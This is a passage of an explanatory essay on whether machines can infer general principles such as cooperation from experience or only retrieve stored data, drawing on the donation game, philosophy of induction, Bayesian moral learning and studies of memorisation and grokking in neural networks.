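# Whether machines can infer general principles, such as the value of cooperation, from experience rather than from stored data

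## What counts as inferring a principle and what counts as retrieving it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs whose behaviour depends on data as well as on a programmer's instructions. Examples include programs that recognise faces, programs that play games, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which continue text. These programs often give correct answers that no programmer typed in, and they can do so by retrieval or by inference from experience. In retrieval, a program finds the answer, or a near match that already contains it, among the items it has stored. In inference from experience, it combines many observations into a general conclusion that no single one of them contains, and answers from that conclusion. A general principle here means a statement or rule that covers cases the learner has not yet met.

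The value of cooperation is a convenient example because a machine can acquire it in several ways. A programmer can write it in as an instruction. A language model can learn it from books in its training data. A program that plays against the same partner repeatedly may learn that it loses more than it gains by cheating.

### The donation game

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, is about the simplest case. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses *c* points and gives the other player *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*, while defecting changes neither player's points. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to study learning machines. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each player gets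 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 point and the other gets 3.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting leaves a player one point better off whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 by cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each move is the best reply to the other. Repetition changes the problem because a player can then base the next move on what the partner did before.

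### A table of past games and a two-line rule

Suppose one program plays five-round donation games from a table of past games. For every sequence of moves that the partner may have made so far, the table lists a move to make. It needs one entry for the opening round and then 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the later ones, 31 in all. Another program has two lines:

1. In the first round, cooperate.
2. In every later round, do what the partner did in the round before.

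Suppose also that the games in the table came from a player who followed this rule, which game theorists call tit for tat. The two programs agree in all 31 situations, so nobody who watched only five-round games could tell them apart. The table has no entry for round six. It would need 1,048,575 entries to cover twenty rounds, while the two lines would not change.

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the same contrast with a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. They build calculators by entering sums into a giant table by hand. Such a calculator reports an error for two hundred plus two hundred because its table stops at one hundred. Some of the people want to enter more sums, others hope that more computing power or a brain scan will help, and none of them tries to discover how addition works.

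The line between table and rule is less sharp than the parable makes it look. Give the table program one further instruction: if a sequence is too long, drop the oldest moves and look up the rest. It now plays round six correctly, and round sixty as well. Every answer still comes from a stored item, so this is retrieval of a near match, and it works because the added instruction carries a general assumption, that old moves do not matter. A mechanic who repairs an engine by remembering another with the same symptoms relies on an assumption of that kind too, about which differences between engines he can ignore. (No list of cases settles by itself which differences matter, which is the old philosophical problem of induction.)

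### From Lovelace to Cyc

Doubts about whether a machine could arrive at a principle of its own are older than electronic computers. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If that holds for all machines, a machine can contain only principles that people put there.

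The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave two replies to the charge that a machine can produce nothing new. He first argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that all the consequences of a fact "spring into the mind" along with it. They do not, so there is some merit in working them out. This answers the charge, but it concerns only the consequences of what people have already supplied. His second reply was a proposal to build a machine that learns. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing had built one such "child machine" and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to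 count as a success.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey little information. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have a language for giving the machine orders, alongside the rewards.

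In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed an "advice taker", a program that would hold statements in a formal language and deduce their immediate consequences. It would do more than retrieve, because its conclusions need not already be in its store. But it would deduce them from premises that people gave it, whereas a program that infers a principle from experience has to produce the general premise itself. McCarthy said that programs which learn from experience as well as people do were the ultimate objective and a long way off. He illustrated this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position and also remembered old games, so that it could deviate from its earlier play when it reached a position it had once lost. McCarthy wrote that no existing or proposed scheme could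 discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers. He thought a machine would first need a fairly simple way to represent such an abstraction, and the only way he knew of was language.

The largest attempt to supply the premises by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had gone into the project and that people had written roughly a million common-sense axioms for it. He expected the stored knowledge to support language understanding and machine learning soon. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the system grew to some 30 million assertions after $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work, but the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came.

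One of the proposals that Yudkowsky's parable mocks is a machine that would learn arithmetic by reading the Web. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a reply to the parable, objects that large language models did acquire a wide range of abilities from internet text. The essay still grants part of the older worry: having a collection of facts that fit a rule is different from having the rule, and getting from one to the other takes induction. Whether a particular answer from a language model rests on a rule has to be settled case by case.

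### Where the conclusion came from and how the machine stores it

Reinforcement learning, a modern successor to Turing's reward signal, is learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The program acts, receives a reward, adjusts its estimate of how good that action is in that situation, and acts again. Since an action can also affect later rounds, the estimate has to include future rewards, weighted by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward in the round after that γ² times, and so on. Suppose a partner cooperates until the learner defects and never cooperates again afterwards. Cooperating brings the learner 2 points in every round, while defecting brings 3 points once and then nothing. At γ = 0.9, the rewards for cooperating add up to 20 over an endless game, far more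 than 3. At γ = 0.1, they add up to only about 2.2, so defecting is the better choice.

Q-learning, one of the methods that Geng and colleagues study, keeps its estimates in a lookup table, with one number for each pair of situation and action. Each number summarizes many rounds, including what tended to follow them, rather than recording a particular game. If the program observes only the two moves of the previous round, there are four situations and two actions, so it needs only eight numbers to play a game of any length. Because a table can hold a general policy, the presence of something in a table is little evidence of whether a machine inferred it.

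Learning from experience and using stored data therefore overlap, since a machine that kept nothing from its experience would have learned nothing. Stored data can also come from inference. Besides the axioms that people entered, Cyc held millions of conclusions that it had inferred and cached (saved for reuse). When asked for one of these again, it only had to look it up, even though nobody had entered it.

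So we have to ask whether a machine stores separate cases or something that covers further cases, and whether it worked out the conclusion or somebody supplied it. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A programmer who types in the two lines of tit for tat gives a machine a general principle that it did not infer. Samuel's program got its lost positions from its own play, but a list of lost positions is not a principle. Whether the conclusion is true doesn't affect the distinction. In Turing's example, most English children conclude from what they hear around them that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. They have made a bad inference from experience, whereas a pupil who recites the correct view from a textbook has retrieved it.

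First-hand experience consists of the observations and rewards that follow from a system's own actions, such as the points a program earns in the donation game. Recorded experience is other people's experience written down, and the text on which developers train language models contains a great deal of it. Both kinds allow inference and retrieval. Samuel's program shows that a system can retrieve from first-hand experience. Recorded experience can also support inference. A library contains the sentence "cooperation is beneficial in the long run", which a reader can repeat, but it also contains thousands of accounts of partnerships, feuds and broken agreements, from which a reader who had never seen the sentence might work it out.

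Recorded experience makes it harder to tell whether a machine inferred a principle or retrieved it, because the records contain both the conclusion and the evidence for it. Imitation raises a similar difficulty. Geng and colleagues note that most earlier research on how cooperation arises looked at natural selection or social learning, where strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. The spread of a strategy through copying does not show that an individual could have learned it alone.

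### Three strengths of the cooperation principle

"The machine has learned the value of cooperation" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that cooperation brings more reward than defection under these conditions. This describes a regularity, and the conditions are part of it. With the unforgiving partner above, the claim is true at γ = 0.9 and false at γ = 0.1, and it is always false in a single round.

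"Cooperate with those who cooperate" is a policy of conduct that a machine can follow without any information about why it is beneficial. The two-line program contains no payoffs. If cooperating took 4 points from each player instead of 1, while the benefit stayed at 3, the program would still cooperate with a copy of itself, and each would lose one point per round.

"One ought to cooperate" is a norm, a rule about what members of a group ought to do, upheld by shared expectations and often by sanctions. It also applies to a player who could profit from defecting and never suffer for it. Ethicists have long debated whether any number of facts about payoffs could establish such a norm.

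McCarthy's design separated descriptions from commands. The advice taker was to deduce both declarative and imperative sentences, and to act when it deduced an imperative. If it were told only that cooperation is beneficial, it would have no reason to act. It would also need to be told what its users wanted. Turing's example is less reassuring because the machine gets a command from authority alone. From "Everything that teacher says is true" and the teacher's words "Do your homework now", it derives the command to do its homework. It could accept "cooperate" in the same way, without having played any rounds of a game.

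### Three tests

The obvious way for an observer to tell inference from retrieval is to present new cases. The plain table of five-round games fails at round six, just as the calculators in *Artificial Addition* fail at two hundred plus two hundred. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, though, because the table program that drops the oldest moves also passes. New cases are informative only if they differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the answer.

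A tester can try to distinguish inference from retrieval by keeping the story and wording the same and changing the payoffs until the right answer changes. *Truly Part Of You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an arithmetical version, in which someone who has only been told that two plus four equals six cannot get from there to two plus five. In the donation game, the tester can raise the cost to 4 and see whether the machine still recommends cooperation. A machine can fail this test even if it learned from experience. A Q-learning program will fail at first because its eight numbers reflect the old payoffs until further play corrects them. It worked out its policy from experience, but it lacks the regularity that connects payoffs to good play.

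The remaining test is to search the training data for an item that already contains the answer. This is easy for a program that began with blank estimates and learned only from its own rounds, because its history contains only moves and points. It is harder for a language model, because the training text is enormous, the answer may appear only as a paraphrase, and finding it does not prove that the model relied on it. *Truly Part Of You* offers a stricter version as a thought experiment, which asks whether someone who had a piece of knowledge deleted could regenerate it from what is left. The test gets harder as more is deleted. Someone who lost every proof of Pythagoras' theorem would only have to prove it again, but someone who also lost the theorem would first have to notice that there was a theorem to prove.

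## Why experience fixes a general rule only with prior assumptions

The cases a learner has seen do not determine how it should treat new ones. The table program could handle round six only by assuming that old moves do not matter. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that every learner needs some such assumption, and computer scientists have since proved a version of the claim. People disagree more about how much a learner must assume, especially when the rules are moral.

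### Instances and general truths

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote his *New Essays on Human Understanding* in about 1704 as a reply to John Locke, but it was not published until 1765. In the preface, he argued that the senses give people only instances, and that no number of instances can establish that a general truth holds necessarily and everywhere. The Greeks and Romans, for example, had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to make this a universal rule, because the summer sun stays up for weeks on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Leibniz thought that animals rely on instances alone, expecting whatever happened before in a similar-looking case, and that this makes them easy for people to trap. He thought people can do better because the mind contributes principles of its own, as in arithmetic.

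David Hume's doubt, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), also covers modest predictions about the next case. Bread has nourished him so far, and he expects it to nourish him tomorrow. Logic does not guarantee this, since the course of nature could change overnight without contradiction. The past success of such expectations does not justify them either, because arguing from past success to future success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that people make this step by habit, not by argument. Likewise, a player whose partner has returned every favour for fifty rounds must assume that the future will resemble the past to conclude from those rounds that the partner will return the next one.

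### Cooperating until round 100

Even if we grant Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past, it cannot do so in every respect. Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a learner's predictions depend on which respect it chooses. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second rule implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

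The same problem arises in the donation game. An observer has watched a player cooperate for 99 rounds and wants to know the player's policy. Both "always cooperate" and "cooperate through round 99, then defect" fit these observations. Watching round 100 will eliminate one of them, but if the player cooperates again, "cooperate through round 100, then defect" will fit just as well as "always cooperate".

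By Goodman's argument, the second policy isn't artificial just because it mentions a particular round, since whether a policy mentions one depends on the vocabulary. Let "cofect" mean cooperating before round 100 and defecting from round 100 on, and let "deperate" mean the reverse. Somebody who grew up with these words would describe the second policy simply as cofecting. They would find "cooperate" and "defect" as contrived as we find their words, and would say that the ordinary cooperator cofects for 99 rounds and deperates ever after.

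In games, the policy of cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting may even be the better guess. If the player knows that round 100 is the last, their move in it can't affect a later round, so defecting benefits them just as it does in a single game. An observer who knows this has good reason to predict defection from the same 99 observations.

Goodman's solution was that people rightly prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in predictions and no such record with "grue". That seems a fair description of what people do, but it is less help to a new learner, which has no record with either word.

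### No free lunch

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Examples include a preference for simple rules and the assumption that similar cases have similar answers. Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report that a learner without any bias can only repeat its training cases.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every way the world could be, with each counted equally. For example, the five-round games of tit for tat fix the right move in 31 situations. A sixth round adds 32 more, one for each sequence of five moves by the partner, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill these in. All of them agree with the five-round games. In any given sixth-round situation, the player cooperates in half of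 them and defects in the other half. Someone who predicts round six by tit for tat will therefore be right in 16 of the 32 situations on average, as will someone who predicts the opposite or tosses a coin.

Despite the theorem, some methods can work better than others in practice. The theorem's average gives equal weight to each of the 4.3 billion continuations, most of which have no pattern, and few people believe the world is like that. A method can therefore beat the coin only if its bias suits the world it is used in. Whether a given bias does so depends on unobserved cases, so Hume's problem applies to it too.

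### What Bayes' rule adds

A learner that does have assumptions can state them as probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

The prior, P(*h*), is the probability the learner assigns to hypothesis *h* before seeing the data *d*. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is how probable the data would be if *h* were true. P(*d*) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the learner compares two hypotheses.

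Updating on evidence does little to solve Goodman's problem. Suppose the observer gives "always cooperate" a prior of one half and spreads the other half evenly over a thousand rivals, in which the player first defects in round 1, round 2 and so on up to round 1,000. Ninety-nine rounds of cooperation eliminate 99 rivals. The other 901 made those rounds as likely as "always cooperate" did, so the probability of the general rule rises only from 50 per cent to about 53. The observer now puts the chance of a defection in round 100 at about one in 1,900. That low figure comes almost entirely from the prior, since the observer already put the chance of a defection in round 1 at one in 2,000 before the game began. An observer who had instead divided the prior equally between "always cooperate" and "cooperate until round 100" would put the chance of a defection in round 100 at one half, both before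 and after watching the 99 rounds.

We can learn much more from observations when the hypotheses give them different probabilities. Suppose a village has a rule against cheating, and a child is trying to work out how far it extends. There are four ways to cheat (not paying, giving short measure, lying about the goods and walking out on shared work) and three kinds of people to cheat: neighbours, people from other villages, and foreigners. A narrow rule would forbid only the four ways of cheating neighbours, while a wide rule would forbid all 12 combinations. The child hears adults condemn three acts of cheating, all against neighbours.

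Both rules fit. If each example is a random draw from the cases that a rule covers, however, then *n* examples have the likelihood

P(*d* | *h*) = (1 / |*h*|)ⁿ

where |*h*| is the number of cases that the rule covers. For the narrow rule this is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, and for the wide one (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728. The three examples favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If the wide rule were the true one, it would be quite a coincidence that no stranger had come up. Psychologists call this preference for the smallest hypothesis that fits the data the size principle. It does not abolish the prior: a child who began by thinking the wide rule nine times as probable would end up favouring the narrow one by only 3 to 1. And a single rebuke for cheating a foreigner would rule out the narrow rule altogether.

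*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with a friend who secretly picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it 12 times without getting more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but by the formula, the rolls are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

The size principle needs an assumption about how the examples were sampled, in addition to a list of hypotheses and a prior. If the child hears only about neighbours because no stranger ever comes to the village, the absence of strangers from the three examples is not a coincidence, and the examples favour neither rule.

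### Locke against innate rules of conduct

Some philosophers have held that people are born with moral rules, or with much of what it takes to learn them. Locke, whom Leibniz was answering, denied in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that people are born with the rules. Several of his arguments concern cooperation. He observed that even robbers keep faith with one another, because their gang would fall apart otherwise. They treat this as a rule of convenience, and a man who deals fairly with a fellow robber will still rob the next honest traveller. Therefore, the existence of rules of fair dealing everywhere does not prove that anyone was born with them.

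Locke regarded the golden rule, that one should do as one would be done by, as the foundation of all social virtue. But he thought that someone hearing it for the first time could sensibly ask for a reason, which would be absurd if the rule were innate. People who believe in keeping agreements also give quite different reasons for it. A Christian will mention God's command, a follower of Hobbes the state's punishments, and a pagan philosopher the dignity of man. Locke added that people commend the golden rule more than they practise it.

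These arguments work best against the view that newborns already have moral propositions in mind and need only notice them. Leibniz replied that something may be innate as a disposition, as the veins in a block of marble may mark out a statue before anyone carves it. Locke himself granted that people have an innate desire for happiness and aversion to misery. He was willing to call these practical principles, provided they were understood as appetites that contain no truths. A reinforcement learner starts from much the same place, with a reward signal and no rules of conduct.

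### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The modern case for innate moral knowledge borrows from Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail, two of its main proponents, start from how subtle ordinary moral judgements are. Many people judge it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect, a distinction that philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Mikhail argues that this judgement requires keeping track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Children are rarely taught such distinctions, and what they hear and see gives them too little evidence to learn them. Nativists conclude that the mind must supply what the evidence lacks. Jesse Prinz's sceptical essay *Is morality innate* compares the proposed faculty to Chomsky's language acquisition device, and grants that it would explain why people everywhere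 seem to have moral rules.

The nativist premise that children receive little explicit instruction in moral rules has some support. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) reject the nativist conclusion in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, but they agree that hardly anyone outside the law spells out the full scope of a rule. Studies of recorded conversations indicate that parents seldom explain moral rules to young children and mostly say things like "no!" and "don't!" when such rules come up. Yet children have a subtle grasp of some rules by age three.

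A lack of instruction does not imply a lack of evidence. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), argued that the size principle lets a learner infer a rule's scope from examples that nobody meant as a lesson about scope. One example is the distinction between doing something and allowing it to happen. The promises that a child could break are a small part of all the promises that anyone could break. If adults only ever object to the child's own broken promises, then "don't break promises" is a better guess than "see to it that promises are kept", for the same reason that the rule about neighbours was a better guess than the rule about everyone. According to May's review, Nichols gives a similar account of double effect. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer the narrower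 prohibition.

### Testing whether people learn scope statistically

In experiments from 2016, Nichols and colleagues gave participants examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. Participants who had seen only examples in which somebody's action caused an outcome extended the rule to other actions of that kind, but not to people who had failed to prevent the outcome. Only participants whose examples included such failures extended the rule to them.

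One result fits the size principle less well. Ayars and Nichols (2017) note in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough for participants to conclude that the rule covered only actions. One example is weak evidence by the formula, so in the village case it would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. Participants probably already preferred rules about actions before the experiment, and a nativist can say that they were born with this preference.

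Ayars and Nichols suggested that people may learn to expect new rules to concern actions because most of the rules they meet do. Goodman called this kind of generalisation about generalisations an "overhypothesis". For example, someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will draw one red marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be red. To test the idea, Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others three rules that forbade producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome, and three such rules had more effect than one. In the last study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to interpret a new rule as covering accidents. These expectations therefore do change with evidence. But the participants had already met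 many other rules in their lives, and it is still unclear how they first came to expect rules to concern actions.

Partington and colleagues varied the size of the groups directly. They showed 480 adults an island of about a hundred creatures, which in most versions belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon (or a hat, in a second round). A video then showed four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants said whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The table compares their answers with the odds the formula gives if both rules have the same prior.

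| Share of the island in the group that the video showed | Odds for a rule about that group only | Answers that applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 71% |

The answers move in the predicted direction, but much less than the odds do. A fixed tendency to tie rules to groups would not explain this movement, because the two groups behaved alike in every version. Partington and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian model that had no initial preference, and found that people inferred inclusive rules more often than the model did. Participants seem to have started with a prior in favour of rules for everybody.

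A second study tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took the size of the group into account, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone. This fits poorly with theories in which tribal thinking comes first, and somewhat poorly with the statistical theory, which is meant to explain how young children learn. Three- and four-year-olds do make a similar inference about preferences. If someone picks blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, they conclude that the person likes blue flowers.

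Nativists have another good reply. The experimenters gave their participants the concept of a rule, two clearly marked groups and labelled violations. The theory also assumes that the learner already has concepts such as agent, intention and cause, as well as a list of hypotheses to choose from. Showing that a child could learn a distinction statistically, given all that, doesn't show that children do. The act-based rules used in the laboratory are also crude compared with self-defence, negligence or the duty to rescue. May, who is sympathetic to the theory, points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. The theory allows for such wide rules if children get evidence for them, but its proponents have to explain where that evidence comes from. Nichols's *Rational Rules* (2021) extends the approach to the belief that whatever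 no rule forbids is permitted, but this too explains how people fill in rules whose basic materials they already have.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, raises a different doubt. Learning a rule's boundaries from examples makes sense if the rule is arbitrary. But a person can also ask what the rule is for, then extend it to cases where it would serve the same purpose or close a loophole that defeats it. Someone who understands that a rule against cheating neighbours exists to make trade possible may decide that it should protect foreigners too, whatever the three examples suggest.

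### Inferring how much people care about each other

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model in which the learner infers something closer to a purpose. It looks at other people's choices and works out how much weight they give to one another's welfare. In the model, the value of an outcome to person *i* is

(1 − *s*) × *i*'s own welfare + *s* × Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) × *j*'s welfare

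where *s* is how much *i* cares about others in general and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that *i* gives to a particular person *j*. The sum runs over everyone else.

The donation game shows how a player's choices reveal how much she values her partner's welfare. Suppose she gives it *r* times the weight she gives her own. She should cooperate when *r* times her partner's gain exceeds her own loss. If she gives up 1 point so that her partner gets 3, an observer can conclude that *r* is probably above 1/3. If she then declines to give up 2 points for her partner to get 3, *r* is probably below 2/3. These conclusions are only probable because the model lets people make mistakes, though worse mistakes are rarer. The observer can then predict, without having seen either choice, that she will give up 1 point for her partner to get 10 but will refuse to give up 4 for her partner to get 3. Kleiman-Weiner,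 in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, points out that tit for tat and its relatives do not carry over to new payoffs in this way. Agents that have evolved to cooperate in one prisoner's dilemma have not learned to be generous in a slightly different game, because they have a policy for one setting and no general idea of reciprocity.

Learning a separate weight for every pair of people would take far too long. In the simulated society of 20 that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, there are 380 such weights, and a newcomer would add more. The model therefore derives them from relationships:

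*a*(*i*, *j*) = φ(*i*, *j*) + Σ *w*(*p*) × *f*(*p*, *i*, *j*)

Here *f* is 1 if principle *p* applies to the pair and 0 if it does not, *w* is the weight that *i* gives to that principle, and φ is any personal attachment that the principles do not explain. There are six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards people one cooperates with) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). A learner who knows that someone gives kin a high weight can roughly predict how that person will treat a cousin they have just met.

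The model is hierarchical. It assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for that person's group, and it estimates the averages and the individual weights together, so evidence about one member informs guesses about the others. The simulated learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 distinct decisions in which people either paid to help someone or chose which of two others to help. Most of the decisions came from its own kin and group. It soon estimated their weights well, but remained quite unsure about the other group. It also had to infer who had a reciprocal relationship with whom, and it was slower and less accurate with pairs of friends than with the wider cooperative community. Because the same model generated and interpreted the decisions, these results show that the inference can work if people are as the model describes, but they are not evidence that children learn this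 way.

Knowing what other people value does not give the learner values of its own, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added two mechanisms. In external alignment, the learner moves its weights towards those of the people it values, starting with a caregiver. In internal alignment, it adjusts its weights to fit its attachments to particular people. A father who regards gay people as an out-group, and then learns that his son is gay, can remove the conflict by giving everyone more weight. May thinks that something like this explains the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people better than statistical learning does, because attitudes changed in all age groups and no authority announced a wider rule. In the simulations, when a quarter of each generation formed a new random attachment, impartial principles outweighed parochial ones after three generations. When people mostly formed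 attachments to those they already met often, this took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed.

This learner starts with the six principles and with knowledge of who is related to whom and who belongs to which group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether people are born with the principles or derive them from something more abstract. They describe a trade-off for anyone building such a machine. It will learn slowly and generalise badly if too little is built in, but it may be unable to represent the moral views people really hold if too much is.

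### What "from experience" can still mean

A useful test of whether a learner inferred a general principle from experience is whether different observations would have led it to a different conclusion, given the same prior assumptions. Requiring it to have no prior assumptions would rule out every learner. The child in the village passes the test, because the same child with the same prior would have settled on the wide rule if one of the three victims had been a foreigner. The program with tit for tat typed in fails, because it would follow that rule whatever had happened.

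The test's result is a matter of degree. Three rebukes shifted the child's odds by a factor of 27, whereas 99 rounds of cooperation shifted the odds of "always cooperate" by a factor of only about 1.1. Both learners applied Bayes' rule to observations, but the second learner's conclusion came almost entirely from its prior. The content of the prior also matters. A preference for short rules would be just as useful in chess or botany, but a learner that begins with a principle of reciprocity already has part of the answer, even if it must still find out how much weight to give it.

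Assumptions can come from experience, as Ayars and Nichols's overhypotheses may, but a learner needs some prior assumption to acquire them. For people, natural selection may have supplied the first assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* includes the argument that learning takes time and can be dangerous, so innate knowledge would have been an advantage wherever the world stayed constant and mistakes were deadly. If so, those assumptions reflect what happened to a person's ancestors, and the person did not infer them.

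A machine's prior assumptions should in principle be easier to identify, because somebody built the machine. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the assumptions are written in the equations. A machine that learns norms by watching behaviour also needs an assumption about which behaviour is evidence of a norm, and its designers may not have written that assumption down. Prior assumptions are harder still to identify in neural networks, because their biases come from the architecture and the training procedure, and researchers have had to run experiments to discover those biases.

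## How trained networks store facts and learn rules

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have many billions of them. To train one, a program feeds it an example, measures the error in its answer (the loss), and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error. It then moves all the weights a small step in the better direction and repeats the process with other examples. This procedure, called gradient descent, does not produce a list of past cases or a written rule. Each weight affects many different answers, so reading the weights one by one does not show whether the network looked an answer up or worked it out.

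### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory treated memorisation and generalisation as opposed, because a model flexible enough to fit any labels has no guarantee of doing well on new cases. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers were that flexible. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts that the networks could fit entirely random labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Yet the same kind of network recognised new photographs well after training on the correct labels.

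A network that could have memorised its training data may instead have learned something more general, and some inductive bias must favour this. Nobody designed that bias, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Other explanations hold that networks learn shared patterns faster than exceptions. Suppose 95 of every 100 training games come from players of tit for tat and the other five from players who move at random. The 95 games all move the weights towards the same rule, so their effects add up. Each random game moves the weights in a different direction, so the network takes longer to fit it. Neither bias guarantees that the network learns the right rule, since the simplest function that fits the data is sometimes wrong.

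### How a network learned to add on a clock

Modular addition is an unusually clear case of a rule replacing a table. It works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers often use a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, which gives 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains a network on about 3,830 of these pairs and tests it on the other 8,939. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes after 56.

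In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks on such tasks first get the training pairs right and the others wrong, as a table would. If training continues long after that, performance on the unseen pairs suddenly improves. They called this "grokking". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had gone through it. The networks added numbers by turning them into rotations:

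1. For a given frequency ω, a multiple of 2π/113, the network represents the first number, *a*, by cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), which mark a point on a circle. It does the same for the second number, *b*.
2. It multiplies and adds these values to get the point for the sum:
   cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)
   sin(ω(*a* + *b*)) = sin(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)
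3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. On a 113-hour clock, at the lowest frequency, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. At 28 times that frequency it scores only 0.01, so it helps to use more than one frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

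These four steps are the same for all 12,769 pairs and do not compare a pair with any earlier one. A table of the training pairs would give no answers for the other 8,939. Even if each pair were also looked up with its two numbers swapped, the table would cover only about 30 per cent of those 8,939.

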